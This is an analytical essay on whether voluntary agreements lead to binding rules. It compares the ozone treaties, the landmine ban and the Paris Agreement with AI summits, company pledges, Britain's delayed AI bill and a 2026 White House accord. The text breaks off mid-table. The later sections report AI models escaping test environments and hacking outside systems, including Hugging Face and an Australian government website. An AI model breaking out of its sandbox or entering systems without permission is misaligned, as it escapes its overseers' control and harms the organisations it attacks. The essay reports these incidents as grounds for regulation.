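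The limits then tightened quickly. Three years after agreeing to halve production, governments agreed to end it, and Widener Law's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* lists further amendments in 1992, 1997 and 1999. The protocol's rules helped by letting the parties cut a listed chemical faster through an "adjustment", which binds every member without a new round of ratification. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

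The protocol is therefore a stronger example of a stepping stone than the convention. It imposed a modest but real limit, which changed what companies invested in and gave governments a simple way to go further. The convention probably brought the protocol forward somewhat, but governments that wanted controls already had a draft before Vienna, and the ozone hole would have given them a reason to return to it.

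### Landmines: a protocol that campaigners rejected

Governments negotiated the weak landmine agreement under the same convention they now use to discuss autonomous weapons, and both sets of talks worked by consensus. On 3 May 1996, after more than two years of talks, they adopted a revised protocol on mines. The United Nations' *Further Restrictions on Anti-Personnel Land-Mines Adopted by Review Conference on Injurious Weapons* (1996) sets out its terms. New mines had to contain at least eight grams of iron so that deminers could find them. Mines scattered from a distance had to destroy themselves within 30 days with 90 per cent reliability, and a backup had to ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still worked after 120 days. Governments could delay applying these rules to older mines for up to nine years, and there was no independent verification.

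Australia's delegate called the protocol an important first step towards a global ban. Susan Walker of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines told the same meeting that governments had "failed miserably" and had worked hard to keep allowing a weapon they should have outlawed. India's delegate feared that the new rules would legitimise "smart" mines that switch themselves off, and the International Committee of the Red Cross expected the rules to encourage production of a new generation of mines.

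Canada used the closing session to invite governments that favoured a ban to a separate meeting. Maslen and Herby (1998) explain in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* that Canada wanted to keep momentum from slackening. Both worked for the Red Cross and took part in the later negotiations. Fifty governments came to Ottawa as full participants in October 1996. In his closing speech, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking them to return before the end of 1997 to sign a ban. Austria circulated a draft within weeks, and governments discussed it in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels before the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997.

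The organisers in Oslo did not allow opponents to block the treaty. Only governments that had signed a declaration in favour of a ban could vote, and a two-thirds majority could decide any point on which they did not reach consensus. The United States asked for exceptions for Korea and for mines packaged with other weapons, but the other delegations refused. In December, 121 governments signed the Ottawa Treaty, which bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines.

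The UN disarmament office's *CCW Amended Protocol II* attributes the treaty directly to the failure to agree on a total ban in 1996. The timing partly supports this, but it also suggests that the protocol's weakness was only part of the cause. By the UN's count, support for a ban was already growing by nearly three governments a month before the protocol existed, from 14 in September 1995 to 34 in May 1996. It reached about 50 by October, at roughly the same pace. Over the next nine months, after Axworthy had set a deadline, it grew by more than five a month, to the 97 governments that signed the declaration in Brussels. These figures count slightly different things, since calling for a ban is easier than endorsing a treaty text. Still, they show no sign that the protocol satisfied anyone who wanted a ban, and support sped up most after governments were invited to sign one.

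The rejected protocol helped the drafters of the Ottawa Treaty, which replaced it. Austria's draft of the treaty drew on the 1996 negotiations and eventually took over the protocol's definition of "transfer" almost unchanged. The protocol covered mines "primarily designed" to be set off by a person, and the Red Cross worried that governments would claim some other primary purpose for a mine, so the drafters left out the word "primarily".

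The treaty's supporters gave up the membership of the United States, Russia, China and India in return for a strict rule. The 1996 protocol made it easier for the United States to stay out, because the country could point to other obligations. *The Ottawa Mine Ban Convention*, a Heritage Foundation paper that urges the United States not to join, describes the protocol as a basis of American landmine policy. The weak protocol therefore gave the United States an alternative to a ban, even though it spurred some other governments towards one.

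Mines are a growing problem again. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that at least 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020. It also reports new use and production of mines. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to Myanmar and Syria, and notes that the figures include casualties from other unexploded weapons. Some European countries have also left the treaty, according to *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) from MAG, a mine clearance charity. Members can leave on six months' notice unless they are at war when it expires, so a government that fears an invasion can leave before it begins.

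A landmine ban without the major powers still protects people in the countries that join. A similar treaty would give less protection against a danger that one country outside it could impose on everyone.

### Paris: new pledges every five years

The Paris Agreement of 2015 requires every member to submit a climate pledge and to replace it with a more ambitious one every five years. Governments decide how much to promise, and nobody can punish them for missing their targets. The agreement relies on repeated pledges and peer pressure to make weak initial commitments stronger.

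The results are mixed. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, and 2.6°C if governments also meet their targets for 2030 and 2035. In December 2015, when the Paris Agreement was adopted, the same group projected about 3.6°C under policies and 2.7°C under pledges. Its methods have changed since then, so the comparison is rough, but policies seem to have improved much more than near-term pledges. Longer-term promises, such as reaching net zero emissions by mid-century, would lower the projection to 2.1°C if governments kept them.

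Most of the improvement happened several years ago. Climate Action Tracker finds that progress has stalled for five years, and its projection for current policies is now slightly worse than the 2.6°C it gave from 2021 to 2024. Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) reports similar UNEP figures of 2.8°C under current policies and 2.6°C under pledges. A year earlier, the pledge figure was 2.3–2.5°C, and IIASA's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections* attributes 0.1°C of that year's improvement to changes in method.

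The latest climate pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 per cent between 2025 and 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). The least damaging path back to 1.5°C that UNEP considers possible would require a 45 per cent cut. Many governments also missed the February 2025 deadline for these pledges. Down To Earth's *New climate pledges fail to 'move the needle' on warming* reports that only 60 members had filed one by the time of UNEP's report that autumn. A year later, about two thirds of countries had filed one.

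How much of the improvement since 2015 is due to the Paris Agreement is uncertain. Emissions grew by 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8 per cent a year from 2016. *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (Balkan Green Energy News, 2025) reports that UNEP credits the agreement with a key role in lowering the projections. But solar and wind power also spread faster than even optimists had forecast, helped by subsidies that began long before Paris, and the pandemic interrupted emissions growth. Paris may have encouraged governments to buy clean technology a few years earlier than they otherwise would have.

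The annual UN climate conference, COP31, showed the limits of the process in November 2026. The Turkish and Australian presidency proposed an "Antalya pact" that lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected it, and that the conference, the longest COP so far, ended without an overall agreement. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for insisting on language that others could not accept. They write for the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries. Many of those countries were willing to accept the pact despite its weakness on finance. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) puts more of the blame on a small group that blocked any mention of fossil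 fuels.

Governments also failed to agree on guidance for future pledges or on the programme meant to speed up emissions cuts. Under the conference's rules, both subjects go onto the next agenda automatically.

The governments that rejected the pact preferred no milestone to a weak one, as the landmine campaigners had. Some of them are also working outside the consensus. Growing coalitions are promoting plans to move away from fossil fuels, and about 80 countries backed a goal of meeting 35 per cent of final energy demand with electricity by 2035. But these commitments are also voluntary. No government has yet followed Canada's example on mines by setting a date for signing a binding treaty on fossil fuels, and a treaty without the largest producers would leave much of the problem unaddressed.

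### Do popular measures prepare voters for costly ones?

Some climate researchers argue that governments should deliberately start with policies that benefit people, such as subsidies for solar panels, and impose costs later. The subsidies make clean technology cheaper and create companies and customers who would gain from a carbon price. Case studies credit this *policy sequencing* with helping California, Germany and the EU to adopt stricter climate policies. But these places are known for strong climate policy, so the studies provide little evidence of how often the approach fails.

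*Policy sequencing can increase public support for ambitious climate policy* (Montfort, Fesenfeld and colleagues, 2023) looked for the same effect among voters. The researchers surveyed 1,511 Swiss voters in June 2021, around the time of a referendum on a stricter climate law. Each participant rated four pairs of imaginary policy packages on a five-point scale. The packages varied at random in their emissions target, carbon taxes on petrol, heating, food and flights, and use of the revenue. The researchers also asked participants whether existing measures that reward climate-friendly behaviour had influenced them, and counted the electric-car charging stations in each participant's municipality.

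The table shows average support for packages with no petrol tax and with the highest one, 0.56 francs a litre.

| Participants | No petrol tax | Highest petrol tax |
|---|---|---|
| Not influenced by earlier measures | 3.04 | 2.66 |
| Influenced by earlier measures | 3.16 | 3.09 |
| No charging stations nearby | 3.16 | 2.86 |
| Many charging stations nearby | 2.94 | 2.89 |

A high petrol tax put off people who had not been influenced by earlier measures, but hardly bothered those who had. Across all the packages, support was 0.24 points higher among people who perceived much more influence from the earlier measures (two standard deviations more).

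Support fell less in places with many charging stations, but mainly because it started lower there, so the result is less impressive than it looks. At the highest tax, the two groups differed by only 0.03 points.

The main weakness is that Montfort and colleagues randomised the packages but not people's experience of earlier policies, and they describe their evidence as correlational. People who already cared about the climate may have been more likely both to notice subsidies and to accept taxes. But the link was strongest on the political right, where such people are rarer. Among the most right-wing voters, those who said earlier measures had influenced them gave average ratings of about 3.6, while those who saw no influence gave 2 to 2.3. That makes general political outlook a less likely explanation, but right-wing voters who credit a climate subsidy with changing their behaviour may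 be unusual in other ways.

In 2021, after years of subsidies, Swiss voters narrowly rejected a law that would have put a carbon price on petrol. The government went back to offering benefits, and in 2023, 59 per cent of voters approved a law based on subsidies. So far this sequence has led to another popular measure but not to a carbon price on petrol.

Sequencing research also studies policies that work differently from pledges. A subsidy gives people money or a cheaper product, so they may want more of the same policy, whereas a declaration rarely gives anyone a stake in the next step. DuPont had such a stake in the CFC phase-out because it was ahead of its competitors in substitutes.

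### Which features separate a stepping stone from a dead end?

Governments usually meet when a date is fixed, but the date rarely determines what they agree. Negotiators met the 1987 target for the ozone protocol and the 1997 deadline for the mine ban, but in both cases many governments already wanted a strict rule. The UN Forum on Forests had a five-year deadline and produced no treaty. Under the Paris Agreement, governments have made three rounds of pledges roughly on schedule. In Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable*, UNEP's head, Inger Andersen, says that they have missed the target each time.

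Automatic tightening has the most direct support, though nearly all of it comes from the Montreal Protocol. The 1987 text set a schedule that began with a freeze and ended with the 50 per cent cut. The final cut would take effect unless a two-thirds majority voted against it, so the stricter rule would apply if governments did nothing. Under the Paris Agreement, governments are only expected to go further each time, and they decide how far. A single success cannot show that automatic tightening would work elsewhere, especially since governments seldom accept it unless they expect they can comply.

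Reporting duties help show whether a rule is working, but there is little evidence that reporting alone leads to stricter rules. At the 1995 workshop, the political scientist David Victor said that the ozone treaty's system for dealing with violations depended critically on national data, and warned that such data would be harder to collect for climate change. In Germany, monitoring even made industry's climate declaration easier to defend as a substitute for a tax.

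UNEP's work between the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol is the best evidence for having a body with staff. Victor added that the ozone treaty's standing committee had four years of practice on simpler cases before its first formal complaint in 1995. Both points are experts' interpretations of a single success. The powerless Forum on Forests also had a secretariat, so the powers staff are given seem to matter more than whether a body has staff.

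The mine ban depended on members' freedom to go further than the protocol. Before the 1996 conference ended, Belgium had outlawed anti-personnel mines, Austria had destroyed its stocks, and Canada had suspended production, export and use. These countries showed that an army could manage without the weapon, and nothing in the protocol stopped them from writing a stricter treaty with anyone who would join. That freedom is common, though. The governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons also have it, but so far they have kept negotiating in Geneva.

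## What followed the AI summits and company pledges of 2023 to 2026?

Since July 2023, governments and companies have announced AI agreements that resemble the Vienna Convention more than the Montreal Protocol. The table lists the main ones, none of which is legally binding.

| Milestone | Who agreed | Main promise | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies, 16 by July 2024 | Test models before release, protect them from theft, publish their limits | President Biden made some reporting compulsory in October 2023; President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
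| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Cooperate on the risks of frontier AI | Government safety institutes and an international scientific report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU; separately, 16 companies, later 20 | A network of institutes; published company safety frameworks | 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework by December 2025 |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, without the US or UK | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI | A further summit in Delhi |
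| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, August 2025 | UN General Assembly | Yearly scientific assessments and yearly talks | Appointment of 40 experts; talks set for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027 |
| Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US, UK and China | Wider access to AI; voluntary cooperation on trustworthy AI | A further summit planned in Switzerland in 2027 |
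| G20 ministers' statement, September 2026 | Ministers from the G20, a group of large economies | A political statement, with no legal duties for companies | A leaders' summit in Miami, then a British presidency in 2027 |

The General Assembly limited the UN bodies to non-military AI and asked the panel for an annual summary that informs policy without prescribing it. The Dialogue can discuss AI governance but cannot adopt rules, so it comes close to what Dimitrov calls an empty institution. The panel can't make rules either, but it could still be useful, as UNEP's ozone scientists were. The G20 is much smaller than the UN and includes both the United States and China, which makes it attractive to anyone seeking a deal between the two.

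### Did companies keep their promises?

The White House commitments have been assessed most fully. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on eight promises, using only their public disclosures. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run a copy of a model, with an average of 17 per cent and 11 companies scoring zero.

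A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Companies have good reasons to keep security measures quiet, and the average includes firms such as Salesforce that mainly build products for businesses. But outsiders cannot tell secret compliance from none, which is a serious weakness in a pledge meant to reassure them. The scores also do not show how much the pledge changed what companies did. OpenAI had outside experts test GPT-4 before the White House asked for anything, so it would have earned some of its 83 per cent without the pledge.

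The Seoul promise is easier to check because it had a deadline. Companies agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, including the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025, all from signatories. The eight companies missing from its count included Mistral of France and Zhipu of China. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the days before the summit, so the deadline seems to have had some effect.

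The number of frameworks reveals little about their contents, and a company can rewrite its own. But California law now requires the largest developers to publish one. Incomplete compliance may also affect political support for legislation. In the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, officials lost much less enthusiasm for a law when only part of an industry had made a promise. Officials who know that eight of 20 companies had missed the deadline by ten months should be similarly hard to reassure.

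Britain cared most about the promise of access to models before release. At Bletchley, ten countries and several leading companies signed a separate paper providing for testing by government agencies, according to Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*. Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* reported that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak listed a deal to vet models among the summit's achievements.

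Within seven months, a House of Commons committee was worried by press reports that Britain's new AI Safety Institute could not access some models, Computer Weekly reported. The committee wanted the next government to name any developer that withheld a model and to be ready to legislate quickly if regulators lacked the powers they needed, according to WiredGov. The problem returned in 2026, when Anthropic declined to give the institute early access to its then-latest model. Koopman (2026), in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*, reported that MPs then summoned Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to discuss whether testing should become compulsory. The pledge gave legislators a definite promise to check and a reason to demand a law when companies fell short, as defenders of pledges hope.

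### From extreme risks to adoption

The British government built the Bletchley agenda mainly around extreme risks from misuse of frontier AI or loss of human control over it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) noted that the organisers widened this focus somewhat in the weeks before the summit. Even so, governments were discussing two of the questions on which harder limits depend: how dangerous a model has to be before nobody should release it, and whether a public authority may inspect it before release.

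The Seoul summit went further on the first question. Besides the companies' promises, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks and to develop proposals before the next summit. This was probably the closest the summits came to preparing a harder limit, because without an agreed threshold, regulators with the power to block a model have no common standard for when to use that power.

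The Paris statement contained no thresholds. According to BusinessCloud, it called for AI that was open, inclusive, sustainable and "transparent, safe, secure and trustworthy". The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concluded that the summit was about accelerating AI and adapting to political realities after recent elections, and that the appetite for significant regulation seemed to have waned. Refusing to sign the statement did not always mean wanting fewer rules. The British government said the statement did not reflect its positions on "opportunity and security", and a spokesperson added that it did not do enough to address harder questions about national security.

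By the Delhi summit, the main subject was how to spread the benefits of AI. One of the summit's seven working groups dealt with safe and trusted AI, and the declaration relied on voluntary initiatives. But the governments had stopped trying to decide together when a model would be too dangerous to release. A few days later, Kanishka Narayan, then Britain's minister for AI opportunities, told MPs and peers that the central question in Delhi had been how to combine adoption with trust and safety (transcript in Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

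### Why did the agenda change?

Displacement is one possible explanation. Bletchley let leaders say they were dealing with the danger, and Sunak's government had no plans for an AI law. But demand for a law grew in Britain over the following months. In February 2024 the opposition Labour Party said it would replace the voluntary testing agreement with a legal requirement, and it won the July election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the most powerful models. Labour would have had no reason to make either promise if Bletchley had satisfied British politicians.

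A change of government explains more of what happened in the United States. Three months after the White House commitments, President Biden ordered developers of very large models to report their safety tests to the government, which made the commitments look like a first step toward binding rules. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, three weeks before the Paris summit.

Britain fits this explanation less well, because Labour came to power wanting more AI law than the Conservatives had, and changed direction afterwards. BusinessCloud says the new government dropped its predecessor's cautious approach. Critch and Luke's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* connects the government's refusal to sign in Paris with its mission to raise economic growth.

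Competition had been pushing in the same direction since before either election. According to SCL, a society for technology lawyers, a House of Lords committee reported in early 2024 that Britain had concentrated too much on a narrow view of AI safety and risked falling behind its competitors. It also warned that large AI companies might capture their regulators, so it was not simply arguing for looser rules. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American ones at a much lower price, and France used the Paris summit to announce €109 billion of investment in AI. EU members attended the same summits and still passed the AI Act in 2024, so attending summits does not by itself stop governments from legislating, though the EU had been working on its law since 2021.

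Competition and the change of president therefore explain the softer agenda better than displacement does. But the format of the summits probably made it easier to drop the hard questions. Each host chose its own priorities, and no permanent body was responsible for finishing an earlier summit's work, whereas UNEP had taken charge of the ozone protocol left unfinished in Vienna. Ministers at Seoul left the thresholds for the Paris summit, whose host was free to drop them.

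The question of control returned in 2026. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) attributes the growing pressure on the British government partly to an Anthropic researcher's resignation in protest at AI companies' behaviour, and to reports that AI agents had attacked government systems in Australia, the United States and Canada. This fits the argument in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis.

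### What the summits built

Defenders of the summits point first to the AI safety institutes. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit, and the United States announced one at the summit. In Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to connect these institutes in a network, as the British government announced in *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*. The network still exists, chaired by Britain, but it is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which shows how priorities have moved. The British institute likewise became the AI Security Institute in 2025.

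The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government had set up months before Bletchley, so the summits deserve only part of the credit for it. It has survived two changes of prime minister and one change of governing party. Carnegie Endowment (2026) credits both Conservative and Labour governments with building British capacity in AI over three years. The institutes in other countries are better evidence that the summits had an effect, since several governments created theirs only after Bletchley.

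Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, chairs the large group of experts who write it. They published an interim version before the Seoul summit and full reports before the Paris and Delhi summits. The report summarises evidence and recommends no policies, so it cannot restrict anyone, but the evidence makes it harder for a government to claim that the risks are imaginary.

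An institute can also create pressure for harder limits, much as Peters and Hogwood would expect of an agency that outlives the surge of concern that led to it. The AI Security Institute might not exist without the Bletchley summit. In November 2026 it wrote to the prime minister that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The prime minister published the letter and quoted from it in Parliament.

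Ministers can also cite the same institutions when they don't want to legislate. In September 2026 a peer asked what Britain was discussing with other governments about regulating superintelligence. In the reply, published in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister mentioned the institute, its exchanges with foreign counterparts and Britain's leadership of the network, and said existing regulators would continue to oversee most AI systems. None of those bodies can stop a company from releasing a model.

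### Britain's promised AI bill

Britain is the clearest case of a government that promised a law on frontier AI and then put an international agreement first. In July 2024 the new government announced in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for legislation, that it intended to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a bill would follow in 2025 and make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding.

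At that stage the pledges were a starting point for legislation. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommended a narrow bill on frontier safety that would build on developers' existing commitments and leave the technical details to a competent authority. But the Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration. In June it reported that they now wanted a broader bill, which would also cover copyright and take at least another year. Heaton (2026) pointed out in *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose* that there was still no bill by September 2026.

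Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, and pressure from Parliament soon increased. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It was more concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress than with loss of control, although it also wanted to ban the most dangerous uses. By the next day more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence proposed by the committee's chair, Alex Sobel. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026).

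Narayan, by now in charge of AI policy and attending Cabinet, gave a different reason for not legislating. He told Labour's autumn conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A technology lawyer told Breese that this overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but that is not a prohibition. A ban on training in Britain also would not protect the country from models built elsewhere.

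The most detailed demand came on 18 November from the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. The government has no statutory right of access to models, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to halt a deployment. Liability rules and whistleblower protection are inadequate. The committee praised the AI Security Institute but stressed that it is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it access to models before release.

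Burnham answered questions from senior MPs twelve days later. He announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out its four proposed guardrails:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
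- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Burnham also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said the AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. He hopes to agree the Compact at the G20 summit in November 2027. When MPs asked about an AI bill, he indicated that common international principles should come before further national legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The government has set no timetable for the bill.

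### The case for agreeing abroad first

As the business committee acknowledged, American and Chinese firms develop the majority of the most advanced models, beyond the reach of British law. Parliament could restrict what these firms sell in Britain, but a loss of control in a Californian data centre could harm British people even if the model was never sold in Britain. On this view, a national law deals with the smaller part of the problem, and the government should use its limited time and influence on the larger part.

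Burnham can also claim that Britain is well placed to bring others together. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported that he called the country an "honest broker", citing its relationships with the EU, the United States and China and the expertise of its institute. A common standard would spare developers from following different rules in each country, and could give other governments a basis for their own laws. If that happened, the Compact would be a step towards laws on a larger scale than any British bill could achieve.

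In his speech to the United Nations in September, Burnham compared the task to the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when G20 governments agreed on common principles and then put them into effect at home. The comparison supports coordination more than it supports waiting for international agreement, because Britain passed its Banking Act in February 2009, while the G20 talks were still going on. Governments also had little choice by then, because banks were already failing.

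### The case for legislating now

The G20 works by consensus, and the United States, one of its members, opposes the project. Hours before Burnham's UN speech, Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI and said that America would "encourage it, not rein it in", according to Koopman. Even Krasodomski (2026), who supports British leadership, writes in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that it needs the United States and China on board. If a British law has to wait for the Compact, the governments least willing to restrict AI can delay that law even though they have no vote in Britain. They can also weaken the Compact first, as Russia weakened the mandate on autonomous weapons.

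Parliament can act alone on many of the ten gaps the committee identified. For example, it can protect whistleblowers in Britain and require incident reports from companies that operate there. A right to test models before their British release would be harder to enforce against a foreign developer, which might delay the release, but the voluntary system has not guaranteed early access either.

The four guardrails also leave out much of what the committee asked for. They cover incident reporting and independent checks, but not liability or approval before release. The promise that people can "step in" could become a power to halt a dangerous system, though the government has not said who would hold it. Even a fully successful Compact along these lines could leave the main harder limits for later.

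In September 2024 Britain signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which binds the countries that ratify it. Almost two years later Britain had still not ratified it, and Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a member of the House of Lords asking when the government would. That weakens the argument that a lack of international agreement holds back action at home.

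The choice between domestic legislation and an international convention is partly artificial. The business committee recommended both and warned that each has limitations on its own. A draft bill might even help British negotiators, who could offer other governments a text they had already tried to make workable. Some countries are not waiting for the G20. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham* reported that Norway and Finland had launched an initiative in September for international control of AI, and that more than 20 countries had joined, including Germany and Canada. A smaller group could set stricter terms, as one did with landmines, but it would not include the countries where companies build most frontier models.

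### Has the Compact displaced the bill?

The Compact cannot explain the first two years of delay, because nobody had proposed it yet. It probably did not stop a bill that was about to appear, either, since Narayan had already argued against one on other grounds. But it has given ministers a better reason to wait. Lawyers could easily challenge the claim that copyright law bans superintelligence, but it is much harder to object to a prime minister who agrees that the danger is serious and is asking other governments to act.

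Campaigners have not been reassured so far. On 1 December, the day after Burnham spoke, a group of organisations and experts published Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), which criticised the government's "continued failure" to deliver rights-based regulation. They had probably written most of it before the announcement, and a few days is too soon to measure any effect. MPs' actions during 2027 will be better evidence. The business committee has already asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention that year. If its members focus on the convention and stop asking about powers to halt a deployment, the Compact will have diverted some of the strongest pressure for a law.

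Burnham conceded that the technology might force governments to introduce safeguards before November 2027. If Britain waits until then, it will have gone more than three years since the King's Speech without a bill. The next general election is due by August 2029, so a bill introduced in early 2028 would have about a year and a half to pass and take effect under the government that promised it. Ministers could reduce the risk of running out of time by committing to a date for the bill that does not depend on the G20.

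## Did the White House accord of September 2026 weaken the push for a law?

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety at the White House. It is a good test of whether voluntary agreements displace laws, because demand for a law was unusually high and the accord committed the companies to little. Reporters had also questioned congressional leaders about AI legislation two weeks earlier, so we can compare what the same people said before the accord and on the day it was signed.

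### A summer of incidents and a stalled Congress

Much of the demand for regulation came from a series of break-ins by AI models. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* says this incident set off the latest push for safety. Meta disclosed a testing incident in August. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) says Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. In the week before the accord, OpenAI revealed that one of its agents had hacked an Australian government website during testing. Euronews' *Top AI and tech firms sign 'morally binding' accord to 'self-police' development* (2026) describes massive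 pressure from the public and lawmakers to regulate the industry.

Company leaders were asking for rules too, but they wanted different kinds. At a summer meeting of the G7, a group of rich democracies, they proposed sharing oversight with governments through a common system for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urged governments to agree, provided that they and civil society took part in the process and the results were enforceable. By September some executives also wanted to slow the development of frontier models, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei was the most outspoken. These calls for rules were not necessarily calls for harder limits, because an executive who sincerely wants regulation may be content with a standards body.

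Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (15 September 2026) reported that neither party in Congress had united behind a plan and that some members doubted Congress needed to act. Speaker Mike Johnson said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." In the Senate, the Republican leader, John Thune, was writing a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, but was unsure it would gain support. His deputy, John Barrasso, saw no solution close to a vote. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee and was working on the same bill, wondered whether the parties could agree. The committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, was not in those negotiations and opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard.

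Johnson also said that day that he and Trump were "summoning" AI leaders to the White House. Some legislators may have decided to wait for the outcome, so the accord could have affected them before anyone signed it. But Johnson already preferred self-regulation, and Trump had called the danger a "hoax".

### What the companies signed

Trump called the document the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading, because the accord covers ordinary frontier models as well as any future system far beyond human ability. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The White House also released the accord under a plainer title, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It has one page of text and one page of signatures from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia.

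The text describes four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems are fixed.

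The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and share good practice.

Mascellino reports that the accord says companies "should" establish these layers. Lawyers usually read "should" as a recommendation and "shall" or "must" as a duty. The wording matters less here than it would in a statute, because the signatories also said they were committed to the steps, and nobody could enforce the accord even if it said "must". It creates no new regulatory requirements, and the White House announced no penalty or enforcement mechanism. The external auditor reports its findings to the company's own directors.

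Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had already promised them. The accord was therefore shallow, but it covered most of the leading American developers. In the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, officials found a shallow promise from a whole industry as reassuring as a deep one.

Unlike the officials in that experiment, Americans who heard about the accord could doubt it, and they had reason to. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes both the signing and the Times report.

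The accord also says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps" into laws and regulations. Supporters of a law can quote this as a concession from a president who had said two weeks earlier that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president. The concession is small, since the accord sets no date and refers only to "these steps". A law that codified them would require audits and board committees, but it would not need to include approval before release, liability or a cap on capabilities.

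### The same day in the Senate

Before the White House published the accord, Sen. Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill that would create an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department. The table compares the bill with the accord.

| | White House accord | Warner's bill |
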